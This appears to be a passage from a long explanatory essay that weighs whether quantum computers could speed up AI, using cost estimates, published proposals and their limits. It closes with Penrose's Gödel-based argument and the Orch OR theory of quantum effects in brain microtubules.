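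Tang's algorithm was hardly practical. Its guaranteed running time contained powers as high as 33, although Aaronson expected it to run much faster in practice. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, argues that dequantized algorithms still appear slower than the classical methods people ordinarily use, and that quantum computers keep a polynomial advantage over them, sometimes a large one. He co-wrote the algorithm that Tang matched and works for a quantum company, but it is fair to say that Tang removed the exponential advantage for low-rank data and did not rule out a smaller one.

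Dequantization also leaves HHL's speedup intact for sparse matrices of high rank. If quantum computers are faster at anything, HHL must be faster for some equations, because one can encode any quantum algorithm, including Shor's, as a system of equations for HHL to solve, though those equations are very artificial. Kerenidis also cites a recent proof that a technique called quantum oracle sketching gives an exponential quantum advantage in classifying ordinary data.

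### A slowdown of ten trillion

A better algorithm can still take longer if the computer running it is slow enough. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed quantum algorithms with known running times and matched them to jobs in deep learning, such as selecting training data, searching for good settings and multiplying matrices. They then used trends in superconducting hardware to forecast when each might become worth using. An algorithm had to beat a classical computer on the same budget, fit on the available qubits and, for most jobs, finish within a month.

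One estimate is that a dollar currently buys about 10¹³ times fewer operations on a quantum computer than on a GPU. This is because each quantum operation takes about 10³ times as long, error correction adds another factor of 10², and a GPU performs about 10⁸ times as many operations in parallel for the same money. The last factor is so large partly because an IBM chip with 27 qubits cost $5,760 per hour to rent, while a leading GPU cost $2 to $4.

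These prices are a rough guide at best, and they rest on two simplifications that favor the quantum computer. A 27-qubit chip is too small to hold even one of Google's 101-qubit logical qubits, so a machine that could run these algorithms would presumably cost far more, at least until it was mass-produced. The estimate also counts a quantum gate as equal to a FLOP, although a classical chip uses many logic gates for each FLOP.

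Suppose a classical computer needs *N* steps to search through *N* candidates, and a quantum computer needs √*N* steps that are each 10¹³ times as expensive. They break even when

10¹³ × √N = N

Dividing both sides by √*N* gives √*N* = 10¹³, so *N* = 10²⁶. The quantum computer would then take 10¹³ steps, which at 50 microseconds each is 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years. This estimate counts testing a candidate as a single step, but testing a setting for a neural network can require training the network.

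The break-even points for other jobs below assume the same slowdown and step time, use the step counts that Gundlach and colleagues list, and ignore constant factors.

| Job | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size N | Quantum running time at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching N candidates | N | √N | 10²⁶ | 16 years |
| Multiplying two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | 160 trillion years |
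| Attention over N tokens | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ years |
| Clustering N data points | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Under a second |

Gundlach and colleagues forecast that quantum computers would pay off only on problems far larger than those neural networks now involve. For attention, the part of a language model that compares every token in a text with every other, the text would need 10²⁶ tokens, ten trillion times as many as the largest training datasets contain. For matrix multiplication, the matrices would need about 10¹³ rows, while those in a large language model have around 16,000. A search would need to cover around 10²⁴ possibilities, while the largest search for network settings they know of tried several hundred. When they varied their assumptions, quantum matrix multiplication almost never paid off before 2050.

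Clustering looks much better, because an exponential speedup outweighs a slowdown of 10¹³. Developers use clustering to remove duplicates and choose useful training examples. However, the quantum method needs a QRAM and data that fall into well-separated groups. The table also leaves out factors for the number of groups and the number of features, which could greatly increase the running time. Even then, the method would speed up only data preparation, and classical computers would still have to train the network.

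### Training a whole network

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a way to train neural networks exponentially faster on a quantum computer. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long this training would take.

The main difficulty is that HHL solves linear equations, while training isn't linear. Suppose that each training step changes a weight *w* to 0.9*w* + 0.1*w*². One can make this linear by treating *w*² as a separate unknown, *y*, so that the new weight is 0.9*w* + 0.1*y*. But then *y* needs its own update rule. Squaring the new weight gives 0.81*w*² + 0.18*w*³ + 0.01*w*⁴, so *w*³ and *w*⁴ must become unknowns too, and their update rules involve still higher powers, without end. This technique is called Carleman linearization, and it becomes usable if one drops all terms above a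 chosen power.

The proposed training method goes through these steps:

1. A classical computer prunes the network, so that few weights are nonzero, and calculates how the error depends on the weights.
2. It writes the training update as a polynomial and linearizes it. Wolf and colleagues keep terms up to the third power, which turns *d* weights into about *d*³ unknowns.
3. It combines many successive training steps, 100 in their estimate, into one huge system of linear equations.
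4. The quantum computer loads the initial weights and solves the whole system with a version of HHL.
5. Repeated measurements show which final weights are large, and further measurements estimate their values.

The linearization stays accurate only if errors shrink from one step to the next. In the simplest case, this requires the network's error to curve upwards in every direction as the weights change. Wolf and colleagues assume the network meets this condition, which is demanding because an ordinary network's error is flat or curves downwards in many directions.

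They compared the quantum and classical methods in three scenarios of increasing realism. If they count only the time to solve the equations once, and allow 100 nonzero weights, the quantum computer overtakes a classical solver at about 1,000 weights. At that size, both computers need around 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for a network that an ordinary laptop could train in moments by the usual method.

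Including loading and readout moves the crossover point to about a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds. Estimating r nonzero weights to accuracy ε takes r³/ε² successful runs, each of which solves the equations from scratch. For 100 weights and the required accuracy of 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ runs. For 10,000 nonzero weights, the crossover time rises to 10²⁹ seconds.

Both scenarios compare the quantum method with a weak classical one, since nobody trains networks by solving for *d*³ unknowns classically. The most realistic scenario compares the full quantum method with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. The crossover then lies above 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds, more than 20 times the age of the universe. With 100 nonzero weights, the detailed estimate is about 10²¹ parameters and 10²⁰ seconds. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, has about 7 × 10¹¹ parameters.

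Even beyond the crossover, the advantage would be limited to a speedup of about 100 times, however large the network. The classical computer still has to calculate the gradient, the effect of each weight on the error, once every 100 training steps, and this takes time proportional to the number of weights. Ordinary training calculates it at every step.

Many of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume that each logical gate takes 10 nanoseconds, 5,000 times faster than the 50 microseconds used above. They don't count the work of preparing the special states that the most demanding gates consume, or the runs whose measurements come out wrong. They also let the quantum computer return only 100 weights, while ordinary training returns all of them. If the number of nonzero weights grows with the network, the quantum method can beat ordinary training only if that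 number grows more slowly than the fifth root of the total number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, the fifth root is about 250.

The classical computer in the comparison performs only 10⁹ FLOP/s, a millionth of the speed of a leading GPU. Replacing it with such a GPU would raise the crossover to roughly 10²⁷ parameters. Wolf and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could cut the crossover times drastically, but this would work only if quantum computers could also divide up the job.

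Other assumptions put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. The estimate uses an older quantum solver because nobody has published comparable hardware requirements for the better one in the original proposal. Based only on how the two solvers scale, the better one might be about 400,000 times faster. That would nearly cancel the effect of the slow classical processor on the crossover size, but the computation would still take millions of years. More efficient readout would also help, and a network with a suitably regular structure might not need the full gradient calculation. The estimate also ignores the time a classical computer takes to move data in and out of memory.

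### Running a trained network

Readout is less of a problem when running a network than when training one. A language model has to produce only one token at a time, which a measurement can supply directly. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a quantum version of a residual network, a common type of image classifier, that needs no measurements between its layers.

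If a QRAM supplies both the weights and the input, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size, but the exponent grows with the number of layers. If each layer multiplies the running time by that logarithm, an image described by 3,072 numbers gives a factor of about 12 per layer, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ for ten layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, which would make the running time impractical.

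With only the weights in QRAM, Rattew and colleagues obtain a quartic speedup for certain shallow networks, reducing the number of steps to its fourth root. Without QRAM, the speedup is quadratic. Given a slowdown of 10¹³, a quartic speedup helps only when the classical computation takes more than about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. The language model with 100 billion weights described earlier needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a million times fewer. Such a speedup might eventually become useful if quantum hardware got much cheaper, but it would also have to work for deep networks.

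### Networks built from quantum circuits

Researchers can also build a new kind of neural network out of quantum gates, instead of speeding up ordinary ones. Each gate rotates its qubits by an adjustable angle, which serves as a weight. The quantum computer runs the circuit on one example at a time and measures the result, and a classical computer adjusts the angles to reduce the error. This approach doesn't need QRAM, and short circuits can run on existing machines.

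Large circuits of this kind are hard to train. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that if a circuit is generic and its angles start at random values, the slope of the error shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Changing an angle then makes almost no measurable difference, so the classical computer can't determine which way to adjust it. Researchers call this flatness a barren plateau.

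For a circuit with 50 qubits, a typical slope might be about 2⁻²⁵, or one in 30 million. Because measurement results are random, detecting a slope that small takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, runs of the circuit. At a million runs per second, it would take about 36 years to determine whether to increase or decrease one angle.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for instance by building in a symmetry of the data. But the restrictions often confine the computation to a part of the space of amplitudes small enough for a classical computer to track. Pablo Bermejo and colleagues found this for quantum convolutional networks, which had been a leading example of a trainable design. When these networks start from random angles, they can use only information that measurements on a few qubits at a time would reveal. They had done well in earlier tests because the test data were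 easy enough that this information was sufficient.

A quantum circuit should be able to represent useful functions, be trainable, and be hard to simulate on a classical computer, but improving one of these properties tends to harm another. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this conflict as a central unsolved problem of the field. Nobody has proved that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate classically.

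Kerenidis claims to have found a circuit design that is both trainable and hard to simulate classically. His circuits keep a fixed number of qubits, *k*, in state 1. Increasing *k* makes the circuit exponentially harder to simulate with the best known methods, while the slopes used in training shrink only polynomially as the total number of qubits, *n*, grows. At *k* = 100, he estimates that a classical computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations to answer one query, and says that no commercial machine could do this at the necessary rate. But a leading GPU performs that many low-precision operations in a second, so the advantage at this size is small. At *k* = 120, the estimate is about a thousand times higher.

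Training might also remain slow. With *k* = 100 and 400 qubits, Kerenidis's formulas imply 160,000 different circuits for each update of the angles, and about ten million runs of each circuit to detect a typical slope. At a million runs per second, one update would take over two weeks, and training normally takes thousands of updates. This rough estimate ignores constant factors. Kerenidis acknowledges that only experiments on real hardware can show whether the functions these circuits represent are useful as well as hard to simulate.

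Experimental evidence for quantum machine learning is weak so far. A benchmarking study by Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that quantum machine learning models had little or no advantage over classical ones. In *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*, Chang and Cerezo (2025) conclude that the field's capabilities remain unknown after three decades. Quantum learning has measurably improved how experimenters extract information from quantum systems, but for ordinary data such as text and images, its known advantages over classical learning involve contrived problems.

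### What the hardware can do in 2026

The logical qubits described earlier have only stored information or run short circuits. In June 2025, IBM announced that it planned to build a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029 that could run 100 million gates, followed in 2033 by one with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion. These machines might have enough logical qubits for the training method that Liu and colleagues proposed. About 130 can hold all the unknowns for a network with a trillion weights, though the computation needs some more as working space.

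However, the computation would be far too long for them. Wolf and colleagues estimate that solving the equations once for a network with 1,000 weights takes about 10¹⁷ gates, a billion times more than IBM plans for 2029. Gundlach and colleagues found that faster growth in the number of qubits hardly changed their forecasts, because running time was the tighter limit for many of the algorithms. Faster gates made more difference. Photonic quantum computers, which use particles of light, might provide them, but the gates of trapped-ion machines are about a thousand times slower than those of superconducting machines.

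GPUs might also stop improving in the 2030s, which would give quantum computers time to catch up. But for a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup to match a GPU on a search through a trillion candidates, its slowdown relative to the GPU would have to fall from 10¹³ to 10⁶, the square root of a trillion.

A better algorithm could change the outlook more quickly than better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues note that recent work has reduced the computing resources that quantum chemistry algorithms need by many orders of magnitude, and that researchers will find it easier to improve algorithms once they have reliable machines to test them on. Deep learning, for example, advanced largely by experiment. To be useful for AI, a new algorithm would probably need much more than a quadratic speedup on a problem with little data to load and a short answer to read out.

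## What quantum computers could add to AI

Faster training is a weak argument for giving AI quantum hardware. Spiropulu and Neven base much of their case on other uses for a quantum computer in AI, such as processing quantum states directly, simulating molecules, and learning from huge amounts of data with very little memory. They argue that AI with access to a quantum computer will have abilities that AI on classical hardware lacks. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by 2056, a hundred years after the workshop that gave the field its name.

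Both have a stake in the prediction. Neven is a vice president of engineering at Google and leads its Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab, which he founded in 2012. Spiropulu, a professor at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company.

Advocates' most general argument is that computers are physical objects, so the laws of physics determine which operations they can perform, and the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations available. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) argue that a quantum computer could run any existing neural network with a modest overhead, and that the network's designers could then add quantum operations and retrain it. In principle, the result should be at least as good as the original. But the three researchers, who work at Google, acknowledge that many tasks offer no quantum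 advantage, and that cheaper classical hardware is the better choice for those tasks. Quantum operations currently cost about 10¹³ times as much as classical ones, so the added operations would have to be extremely useful.

Quantum hardware can do some things that classical hardware provably cannot. Suppose two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit and must reply with a bit, without communicating. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. No classical strategy wins more than 75% of the time, but players who share entangled qubits can win about 85% of the time. Spiropulu and Neven suggest that AI systems could use entanglement to coordinate in card games, or when trading on exchanges too far apart for messages to arrive in time.

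Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge gaps in their case. One algorithm they describe, which Neven helped develop, would train certain neural networks on *n* examples in about *n* + *t* log *n* steps, where *t* is the number of passes through the data, compared with *t* × *n*² for the usual method. But it needs a QRAM, and they say that building an error-tolerant one is an unsolved problem. Researchers have also proposed quantum versions of most machine learning methods, often with a theoretical reason why they should work better. Spiropulu and Neven write "We don't know yet" about whether these advantages matter in practice. Only trials could settle this, and quantum computers are still too small to run them on useful datasets.

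### Learning from quantum states

An ordinary AI system can learn about a molecule only from measurements, and each measurement destroys most of the information in the molecule's quantum state. A quantum computer could instead store the state itself and process it together with other states before measuring them. Spiropulu and Neven cite a 2022 paper in *Science* by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere, which showed that this can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed. Huang's team also demonstrated the effect on a quantum processor without error correction.

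A simplified example shows why storing states helps. An experimenter can measure a qubit along any of three perpendicular directions, x, y and z, and gets either "up" or "down". Measuring along one direction erases what the qubit would have revealed along the others. Suppose a source repeatedly emits groups of 40 qubits, preparing every group in the same way. For one hidden combination of directions, one per qubit, the number of "downs" is even 95% of the time. For any other combination, it is even half the time. After collecting the data, the experimenter is given a combination and must say whether it is the hidden one.

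There are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations. An experimenter who measures each qubit as it arrives tests only one full combination per group. Better-designed measurements can give a little information about many combinations at once, but the number of groups needed still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

With a quantum memory, the experimenter can keep one group until the next arrives and measure the two together. For each pair of corresponding qubits, the measurement reveals only whether they agree, not which way either one points. It does so along x, y and z at once, even though nobody can measure a single qubit along all three. Along the correct directions, both groups usually have an even number of "downs", so the number of disagreements between them is even about 90% of the time. For a wrong combination of directions, that number is even half the time. Records from about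 600 pairs of groups would be enough to give the right answer for all 10¹⁹ combinations.

No amount of classical computing can make up for this difference, because the information is lost when the experimenter measures each group separately. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the advantage doesn't require entanglement within the groups.

Tomašev and colleagues say it is still unclear which practical problems would benefit from the exponential advantages. Most quantum sensors in use today rely on single particles or on large collections of particles that act independently, while the largest known advantages involve states of many particles. Engineers would also have to transfer those states from a sensor into a quantum computer without destroying them. Spiropulu and Neven hope that connecting sensors to quantum computers will eventually help physicists detect dark matter and rare particles.

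### Quantum computers as a source of training data

A quantum computer could also produce training data for an AI system that runs entirely on ordinary chips. Chemists already train neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, using examples from slow calculations of how electrons behave. The trained network is much faster than those calculations, but it reproduces their errors. The errors tend to be worst when the electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that approximations that treat them more or less separately fail. A quantum computer could supply more accurate examples. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be quantum computers' first real-world contribution to AI.

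Simulations would be especially valuable where experiments are nearly impossible. For instance, engineers working on fusion reactors need to know how hot, dense matter slows down a fast particle passing through it. The temperatures and pressures resemble those in Jupiter's core, and experiments last a few billionths of a second at most. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that collecting one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

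Their main example of what current hardware can do is Google's calculation of out-of-time-order correlators, which measure how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The experimenter lets a set of interacting qubits evolve, disturbs one of them, and then reverses the evolution by applying the inverse of each gate in reverse order. Without the disturbance, every qubit would return to its starting state. The further another qubit ends up from its starting state, the more strongly the disturbance affected it.

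The time a classical computer needs for this calculation grows exponentially with the size of the system. Spiropulu and Neven report that Google's Willow chip did the calculation efficiently, and they call this the first known case of a quantum computer outperforming classical supercomputers on an algorithm relevant to AI. Neven runs the lab that did the experiment. People have sometimes found better classical methods after similar claims, so this advantage may not last.

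The calculation matters in chemistry because many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, which affect each other less the farther apart they are. How a disturbance spreads among a molecule's nuclei therefore depends on the molecule's shape. Chemists can measure the spread in a real molecule by magnetic resonance, use a quantum computer to predict it for possible shapes, and see which prediction fits best. Google and researchers at Berkeley have used such measurements to work out details of the shapes of small organic molecules.

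Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins attached to a drug or a cell membrane, where magnetic resonance often fails. Neural networks that predict protein shapes, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, learned from a database that took scientists fifty years to assemble and contains few examples of such proteins. So far, the method has been tested only on molecules far smaller than proteins.

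Training data can also reduce the need for a quantum computer. Tomašev and colleagues cite several results in which simple classical models, given some examples, could predict properties of quantum systems that are believed to take exponentially long to calculate from scratch. A quantum computer might therefore do a limited number of hard calculations, and a neural network trained on the results could then handle similar cases on ordinary chips. This wouldn't work for every problem. Factoring, for example, probably stays hard for classical computers however many examples they have.

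### Learning from a stream of data with a few qubits

Nearly all the data that today's AI learns from are classical. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, including Neven, Preskill and Huang, claim an exponential advantage in the amount of memory needed to process such data, without a QRAM. The advantage comes from quantum oracle sketching, the technique that Kerenidis cites.

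Many quantum algorithms rely on an oracle, an operation that looks up data in superposition. For a table with 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, the oracle has to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every entry that contains a 1. It can do this gradually because amplitudes are complex numbers, and reversing the sign of a complex number rotates it by 180 degrees.

In quantum oracle sketching, the computer receives randomly chosen entries one at a time. If an entry contains a 1, the computer rotates that entry's amplitude by a small angle and leaves all the others alone. It then discards the entry. With *N* entries in the table and *M* samples, the angle is

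180° × N / M

For 1,000 entries and 100,000 samples, each turn is 1.8 degrees. Each entry comes up about 100 times, so the amplitude of an entry that contains a 1 turns by about 180 degrees in total, while that of an entry that contains a 0 doesn't turn. Some entries come up more often than others by chance, which leaves a typical error of 18 degrees. With 10 million samples, the typical error falls to 1.8 degrees.

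One might expect so much random input to destroy the superposition. For random rotations in general, preventing this takes about *N*² samples, which would cancel the advantage. Here each rotation affects only one entry, so errors in different entries don't add up, and the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to *N*. An algorithm that uses the oracle *Q* times needs a fresh batch of samples each time, and each use must be *Q* times as accurate to keep the total error below ε. It therefore needs about

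M = N × Q² / ε

samples, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the *Q*².

They use a more elaborate version of this technique to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each review becomes a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with one weight per word, and calls the review positive if the sum is above zero. Training chooses the list of weights, w, that minimizes

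‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Each row of X is a review, y lists the correct labels as +1 or −1, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The best weights solve a system of linear equations, so an algorithm derived from HHL can encode them in amplitudes. To classify a new review, the computer uses interference to determine whether the sum is positive or negative. This takes repeated runs but doesn't require reading out all the weights.

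According to their classification theorem, a quantum computer can do this for *N* items with *D* features each. The number of samples it uses is roughly proportional to *N*, and the number of qubits grows only as a power of log *D*. A classical computer whose memory grows no faster than *D*^0.99 can't do it with that many samples. The theorem assumes that the data are sparse and well-conditioned, and that the new item isn't too close to the boundary between the two classes. If the data keep changing while the correct rule stays about the same, the number of samples the classical computer needs grows faster than any polynomial.

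The proof relies on how much a classical computer can remember. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which each useful piece of information is scattered over a block of about *N* samples, so the computer has to keep information in memory from one block to the next. With *S* bits of memory and *M* samples, it can carry at most about *S* × *M*/*N* bits between blocks in total. In the hardest cases, the task requires carrying nearly *N* bits, while the quantum computer needs only about *N* samples. A classical computer with the same number of samples therefore needs nearly *N* bits of memory. Unlike the argument that Shor's algorithm beats classical computers, this proof doesn't assume that any problem takes classical computers a long time.

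It also doesn't contradict Holevo's limit of *n* readable bits in *n* qubits. Nobody could recover the reviews from the quantum computer, which keeps only enough information to answer a particular kind of question about them.

To see how large the saving might be in practice, Zhao and colleagues used IMDb film reviews and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They tested classifiers on both datasets and also tested principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most and can help biologists tell cell types apart. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. To perform equally well, the tested classical methods that also discard each sample had to store about 10,000 times as many numbers, and those that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as many.

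The number of qubits grows very slowly with the size of the data. For a million reviews, a million features, and at most 100,000 nonzero numbers in any row or column, the formula for the classifier gives 64 logical qubits. Doubling all three figures adds three qubits.

### What the memory saving is worth

No quantum computer has run these tests, and simulating the quantum circuits on a classical computer would have been too hard. Zhao and colleagues instead solved the equations directly on classical computers and relied on their proof that the quantum method would reach the same answers. The results therefore assume error-free logical qubits and as many samples as necessary. The figure of fewer than 60 qubits is also for classifying only one new review or cell at a time. Classifying another requires starting again with fresh samples, though the researchers describe a different way to read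 out the result that could produce a reusable classical model.

The theorem shows that no classical computer with little memory can handle every dataset that meets the conditions, including the ones constructed for the proof. It doesn't show that film reviews are hard for such a computer. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum method works on all of these datasets, and that any equally general classical method would have to as well. They leave open whether a classical method designed for film reviews could do better than those they tested.

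The memory needed at this scale is also small. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes, and any modern phone can hold that.

Running time is a more serious problem. If the algorithm learns from 50,000 reviews, uses its oracle 1,000 times and tolerates a total error of 0.1, the formula above gives 5 × 10¹¹ samples. At 50 microseconds per sample, the logical operation time used earlier, a single run would take more than nine months, while a laptop can train this kind of classifier in seconds. The 1,000 uses are a guess, and Zhao and colleagues have yet to work out the full running time. They acknowledge that classical computers with enough memory may be faster in practice, but they hope to do many of the rotations in parallel, because many can happen in any order.

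Zhao's Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. The blogger amithagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI. Really*, objects that such extrapolations ignore an exponential running time. Zhao's post concedes that seeing this contrast would take a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe. The number of samples grows in proportion to the size of the data, so it is exponential in the number of qubits.

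The post suggests particle physics as a more realistic use. The Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data per hour, and physicists have to discard all but perhaps one in 100,000 events. But one petabyte per hour is about 280 gigabytes per second, and a quantum computer that takes 50 microseconds per operation performs only 20,000 operations per second.

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, independently tested the technique on artificial DNA sequences. The task was to match each of 32 sequences with another descended from the same ancestor by comparing how often each four-letter string appeared. In error-free simulations, 8,192 samples were enough to find a correct match 99% of the time, although the sequences contained 16,288 such strings in total. A rough version of the oracle can therefore be good enough,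 which would reduce the time needed.

The circuits, however, needed far more gates than the thousands that current machines can run. Even for a smaller problem with nine qubits, processing 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated rotations of the same entry cut the total to 398,000 at best. These figures are for one simple way of compiling the circuits, and a better one might need far fewer gates.

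Markidis also notes that the qubits would have to stay in superposition while new data arrive and change the computation, which current quantum computing services generally don't allow. He avoided this requirement by having a classical computer process the samples and prepare the circuits in advance, but the proven memory advantage then no longer applies.

Even on ideal hardware, the technique would apply to linear classifiers and principal components, which are much simpler than the neural networks behind current AI. In the post, Zhao writes that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. Tomašev and colleagues speculate that a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits could work alongside a language model and record everything that ever passed through the model, though the module could answer only certain questions, and only a limited number of times. McClean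 co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. Tomašev and colleagues also expect that slow data loading may remain a barrier to practical use.

### Why AI could do without these abilities

If engineers can build reliable quantum computers at a reasonable price, AI systems will probably use them for chemistry and physics, and perhaps for learning from data too large to store. But people manage without these abilities, so human-level AI could too, unless the brain relies on quantum effects that classical computers can't practically reproduce. Neven has co-written a theory that links consciousness, though not necessarily intelligence, to superposition in the brain.

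## Whether the brain uses quantum effects to think

Roger Penrose has made the best-known case that the brain does something no computer could reproduce. He argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no program could establish, so human thought isn't computation. Because a computer can simulate all known physics, he concludes that the brain must use undiscovered physics. He thinks this physics is involved in the collapse of quantum superpositions. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the brain uses it in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside nerve cells.

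### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every step. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then it cannot prove some true statements. He showed how to write, for any such system F, a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the opposite of G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

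The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If a program could match a human mathematician, the statements it accepted as proven would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, and the mathematician can know this.
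3. The mathematician can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. F can't prove G, so the program doesn't match the mathematician after all.

The same reasoning applies to every program, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that mathematical insight is not computable.

Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it, often because of step 2. F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people may be unable to know this about a complicated system. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. A system equivalent to a mathematician's whole mind could be consistent without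 any mathematician being able to tell. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas: either the mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve.

The argument also fails if the program makes mistakes. A computer follows exact rules when it moves bits, but the statements it prints needn't form a consistent system. A program that guesses, relies on analogies and sometimes contradicts itself can assert G along with many other truths and a few falsehoods. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such a program. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture. Human mathematicians also publish false proofs, so a machine could make mistakes and still match them.

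Penrose answers both objections. He grants that mathematicians make errors but notes that they can correct them, and he applies his argument only to conclusions they would regard as beyond doubt after careful reflection. He finds it implausible that these conclusions come from a program too complicated for anyone to understand, because a flawless procedure for advanced mathematics would not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. If a robot learned its mathematics instead, he argues, its builders would know the learning rules and could in principle work out its F.

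These answers don't justify step 2. Natural selection needn't have produced a flawless procedure if a fallible one explains what mathematicians do. And a person can know the rules of a system without knowing whether it is consistent. Frege wrote the rules of his own logical system and didn't know they were inconsistent until Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction.

In 1994 Penrose added an argument meant to avoid this difficulty. Suppose a mathematician comes to believe that she is F, and trusts her own firm conclusions. She must then trust F, and also the larger system F′, which is F plus the belief that she is F. She infers that the Gödel statement for F′ is true. But she used only F and the belief that she is F, so F′ should be able to reach the same conclusion, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Penrose attributes the contradiction to the assumption that she is F.

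The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner, mechanical or not, who is certain that all her firm conclusions are true can derive a contradiction from that certainty, so that certainty is the assumption to give up. Penrose responded that he needs this certainty only for statements that a particular computation never stops. But "F is consistent" is such a statement, since it means that a search for a contradiction in F never stops.

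Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on practical AI. Human mathematicians will only assert a finite number of statements, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The argument doesn't identify any theorem that people can prove but no computer can.

### From uncomputable thought to new physics

If thought were uncomputable, known physics couldn't explain it. A classical computer with enough time can simulate quantum systems, and it can use a random number generator to imitate the random results of measurements.

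He therefore proposes a change to quantum theory. Mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places also puts space and time into a superposition of two slightly different shapes. Penrose suggests that such superpositions are unstable and collapse by themselves after a time of about

t = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the energy it would take to pull the two copies of the mass apart against their gravity. A superposition of a large object collapses almost at once, while a single particle can stay in superposition practically forever. Penrose calls this collapse objective reduction. He adds that its result is neither purely random nor computable. Experimenters have not detected such collapses, and it is hard to see how a finite amount of data could show that the results of these collapses were uncomputable.

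If Penrose's argument is right, any number of ordinary quantum computers would fall short of a mathematician, just as any number of GPUs would, because a quantum computer can't compute anything that a classical computer can't. Only a machine designed to exploit the same kind of collapse might match the mathematician. This conclusion goes further than the view that Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, attributes to Penrose and others, which is that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain successfully.

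### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose and Hameroff published their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in the mid-1990s. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for moving materials. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between slightly different shapes.

According to Orch OR, a tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes and so act as a qubit. Tubulins in many neurons share an entangled state and carry out a quantum computation, which other processes in the cell guide, or "orchestrate". When the state reaches Penrose's threshold, it collapses. The collapse produces a moment of conscious experience and leaves the tubulins in definite shapes, which influence how the neurons fire.

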